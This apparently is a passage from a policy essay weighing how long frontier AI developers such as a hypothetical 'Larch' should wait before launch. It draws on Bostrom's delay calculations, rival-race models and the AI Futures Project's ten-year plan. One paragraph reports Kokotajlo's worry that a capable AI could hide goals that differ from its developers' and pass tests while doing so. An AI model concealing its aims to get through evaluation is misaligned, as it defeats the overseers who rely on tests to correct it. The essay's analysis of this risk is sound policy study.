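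AI models and plans also change faster. A drug usually remains the same substance during FDA review, whereas METR received a second version of an OpenAI model three days after the first. If Larch changed its data on day 20, its reviewers might have to start again, as the EPA's staff sometimes do. Drug companies can also make large changes to a trial after it begins, but the FDA can put a trial on hold at any stage. Inspectors could similarly pause a training run under the LessWrong proposal.

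## The case against waiting, and how to weigh delay against risk

A fixed waiting period delays sound projects along with faulty ones. Opponents of waiting periods argue that delay does more harm in AI than it does with drugs or mergers, because AI might save a huge number of lives and because someone else may build it in the meantime.

Officials who oppose delay have mostly talked about innovation, as President Trump did when he rejected the 90-day draft of Executive Order 14409. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) predicted that the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen would protest loudly against a slowdown. Semafor reported that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. None of these objections includes an estimate of the harm a month's delay would cause. Bostrom's *Optimal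 Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) tried to calculate one.

### Deaths during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 5.1 million over a 30-day review. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

He counts only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 more years. Suppose launching it kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

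That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. If the risk starts at *p* and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *k* a year, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if that is negative. Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). The formula gives these waits:

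| Risk at the start | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety progress is moderately fast, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom also tried discounting future years, which usually lengthens the wait, and assuming a much better life after the launch, which shortens it. The pattern held in both cases.

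The table gives good reason to oppose a moratorium of several decades, but little reason to oppose a review of a month or even a year. At a starting risk of 20 percent, every column allows a delay longer than the 30 days in the American order.

Bostrom's formula also overstates the deaths during a delay of a few months by about a factor of three. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away.

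Delaying one project by a month may not delay any cures. If Larch holds back a model that mainly writes software, its customers lose a month of better software. People also keep the AI they already have, and even the halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would preserve access to current, safe applications. Opponents of a slowdown can reply that nobody knows in advance which project will matter. A general slowdown ten years ago might have delayed AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped medical researchers, although a rule aimed at the most general systems might not have affected it.

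### What the life-years leave out

Bostrom's critics objected most strongly to his counting only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and far less reason to hurry. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work found very long delays could in theory be best on this broader view, if they made extinction less likely. He left a new analysis of the broader view for later, and told his critics that he did not endorse counting only present people as the whole truth about ethics.

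The critics also pointed out that living people want things other than more years for themselves. They may want their children to outlive them, or humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who love their parents have a reason to want an earlier launch. That doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

The 97 percent figure also leaves out two important possibilities. First, the worst outcome in the calculation is death, but a badly controlled superintelligence, or a few people in full control of one, might cause something worse. Second, medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom treats as a variation on his main case. He thinks a 50-year wait might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, because fewer people would die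 during that wait than in ten years at today's rates.

### When to stop, and why a fixed date is crude

Bostrom's more detailed version, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", favours hurrying until the system exists and then pausing before its full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. On this view, the best pause is often months or a few years long.

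This supports model review over plan review, although the Hugging Face incident suggests that somebody should still check the laboratory before the system arrives.

He also argues against any fixed number of days. In one version of his model, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent. The tests are crude, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten. The tests still help, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures, which they can't do if they chose the date beforehand.

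The 30-day period in the American order is open to this criticism. But a fixed period can still be useful if reviewers can end it early or extend it, as the merger agencies can. Without a fixed period, a developer under commercial pressure could decide after one lucky test that it had tested enough.

### Rivals who don't wait

If Larch waits and a less careful company launches first, the public may end up with the more dangerous system. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could produce this result. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or governments might exempt their own military projects. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead, because that ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But in 2026 he thought it was unclear who was leading, and he put any lead at "a small number of months", which is an informed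 impression rather than a measurement.

A national rule can't make foreign developers wait. For Americans, the main worry is China, although the United States has far more computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses a scenario in which the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power before any deal and China has 8 percent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, Larch's lead would shrink more slowly during a wait than its lawyers fear. But rivals can build only on work they can see or copy, so the effect would be weaker if Larch had to publish its plan, because they could keep learning from it during the wait.

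### The case for ten years

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay than anyone proposes for a disclosure period. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes how the world could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence creates. He listed those problems for Lawfare in order of priority: losing control of AI, concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons.

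The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, by the project's figures, and move them into data centres that each country lets the other inspect. Both would then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on making superintelligence safe.

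Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez three reasons why a few months would not be enough. A capable AI might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer had to, so its test results could look fine. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. Safe methods may also be slower. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research.

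His first reason poses the most serious problem for a short review, because extra days help uncover concealed faults only if researchers use them to invent better tests. His second reason suggests reviewing each new training run, since one long wait at the start couldn't cover designs developers adopt later.

The project also has reasons not to wait too long, according to Astral Codex Ten. Deals collapse, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The project estimates that a country hiding 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to build something decisive. Cheaper hardware would eventually let almost anyone train dangerous systems. These reasons help explain the choice of ten years, but they all depend on the project's own forecasts.

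Kokotajlo and his colleagues give anything like the plan only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

Forethought is broadly sympathetic to the plan but warns that it could make a later failure worse. Countries would pause work on the software but keep building computers, so they would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, a year's progress might take two weeks, and in 2040 less than a day. Forethought leans towards limiting computers first and letting software advance slowly.

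This objection is much weaker against a disclosure period. Under the plan, computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early stages. At that rate, if everyone waited 30 days, the world's computing power would grow by 14 percent and runaway progress would be about 10 percent faster. A six-month wait would more than double the computing power and make that progress about 75 percent faster, which is a significant drawback.

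### A simple model of the best wait

The following model is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Larch's finished system has a serious fault with probability *q*. Review removes this risk at a continuous rate *k* a month. Meanwhile a rival may launch first, at a rate *r* a month, with a system that is faulty with probability *s*. The chance that the first launch is faulty if Larch plans to wait *T* months is

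*F* = *s*(1 − e^(−*rT*)) + *q*e^(−(*k* + *r*)*T*)

The first part is the chance that the rival gets there first with a faulty system. The second is the chance that Larch does so despite the review. Ignoring all other costs of delay, *F* is lowest at

*T* = (1/*k*) ln[(*k* + *r*)*q* / (*rs*)]

or at zero if that is negative. Take *q* = 0.2, *k* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.4. The review then removes about 22 percent of the remaining risk each month, and the rival is twice as likely as Larch to launch a faulty system at the start. The table shows *F* for three kinds of rival.

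| Larch's wait | Slow rival (*r* = 0.02) | Faster rival (*r* = 0.10) | Very fast rival (*r* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 month | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| 3 months | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 6 months | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| 12 months | 9% | 28% | 38% |
| **Best wait** | 7.6 months (8%) | 2.2 months (17%) | None (20%) |

The slow rival takes 50 months on average to launch, the faster one 10 months and the very fast one 4 months. A month's review is worthwhile against the slow and faster rivals but slightly harmful against the very fast one, so no single review period suits all three.

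The formula can also give a condition for launching instead of a date. Larch should stop waiting when its remaining risk falls to *rs*/(*k* + *r*). This threshold is about 3 percent with the slow rival, 11 percent with the faster one and 20 percent with the very fast one. If the review goes better or worse than expected, the date moves but the condition stays the same. To apply the condition, Larch would need a way to estimate its remaining risk.

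The model may make waiting look worse than it is, because it assumes that a rival is equally likely to launch on any day. A real competitor may trail by a fairly predictable amount of time. If Larch knew that its very fast rival would launch in exactly four months, it could wait until just before then and cut the risk to about 7 percent. If the rival could instead launch on any day, with the same four-month average, Larch would have no reason to wait.

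The model also counts only the first launch. That suits a system so powerful that whoever launches it decides what happens next, which is how the early transhumanists imagined seed AI. With ordinary frontier systems, the rival launches its faulty system whether Larch goes first or second. So hurrying protects nobody unless Larch's system helps people defend themselves against the rival's.

### Costs, leaks and shared rules

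**Cost of delay.** Suppose people would accept an extra risk of *c* to avoid each month without either system. The best wait becomes

*T* = (1/*k*) ln[(*k* + *r*)*q* / (*rs* + *c*)]

If *c* is one percentage point, the best wait falls from 7.6 to 4.4 months with the slow rival, and from 2.2 to 1.3 months with the faster one. Bostrom's death rates imply that *c* is about 0.2 percentage points if a fault would kill everyone and a sound system would end most deaths. The best wait with the slow rival then falls only to 6.7 months. But if a fault would do a tenth as much harm while the benefits stayed the same, *c* would be ten times as large, and the best wait would be 2.6 months.

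Suppose Larch plans to wait 7.6 months because it expects a slow rival, but a reviewer leaks the design on the first day and *r* rises to 0.10. If Larch keeps to its plan, the chance of a faulty first launch is 23 percent, higher than if it had launched at once. If it shortens the wait to 2.2 months in response to the leak, the chance is 17 percent. A rule that didn't let the waiting period end early would prevent that adjustment.

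The possibility of leaks also came up in a discussion of *AI 2040*. A commenter told the AI Futures Project that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such ideas. A project member replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the arguments that a system is safe. In the model, secrecy might lower both *r* and *k*.

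If a rule makes the faster rival wait as well, and so reduces *r* from 0.10 to 0.02, Larch's best wait rises from 2.2 to 7.6 months and the lowest achievable risk falls from 17 to 8 percent. If the rule instead lets the rival launch just as soon but requires it to be as safe as Larch was at the start (*s* = 0.2), the best wait is 5 months and the risk is 11 percent. With no rival, only the harm from delay limits the wait, which would end after about 13 months at Bostrom's death rates.

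In these examples, having a rival shortens the wait much more than counting the deaths does. Planned Obsolescence explains that this is also why the AI Futures Project wants a deal that binds both countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to have nothing important happen in the scenario before that deal. He now thinks serious American rules would make China more likely to agree. Adopting those rules before a deal would mean accepting the higher *r* for a while in the hope of lowering it later.

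### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has published measurements of these five inputs for a frontier project. Developers report particular faults, but nobody knows what share of finished systems have a fault serious enough to justify holding them back (*q*). Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost nothing to near certainty. Choosing a value for *s* requires the same guess about a competitor that discloses less.

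The speed of review, *k*, is probably the easiest to measure, because testers could record when they found each fault and whether the developer fixed it. It also has a large effect on the answer. With the slow rival and no other costs, a review four times as fast (*k* = 1) would need 3.2 months and cut the risk to 3 percent. A review at a fifth of the original speed (*k* = 0.05) would need 11.2 months and cut the risk only to 17 percent. At *k* = 0.02, waiting would be pointless. A low value is realistic for some kinds of fault, since SIKE's reviewers had years and still missed its fatal flaw.

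A single *k* also doesn't account for Kokotajlo's concern about faults that no test reveals. If half of Larch's original risk came from faults the review could never find, the best wait against the slow rival would be 6 months instead of 7.6, and the chance of a faulty first launch would still be 15 percent.

To estimate *r*, outsiders can compare when companies release similar models, but they can't tell from a release date how soon a company could have launched if it had hurried. Secret projects are even harder to assess. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project reports "substantial uncertainty" about them and says that its members had different intuitions.

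The loss from delay, *c*, depends partly on values, such as how much future generations count. The factual part is how many months a given wait would delay a cure or a defence against attack. A company could estimate this for one product if it knew what customers would use it for. But Larch's rivals might supply much the same product in the meantime, and then most of the loss would fall on Larch rather than on patients.
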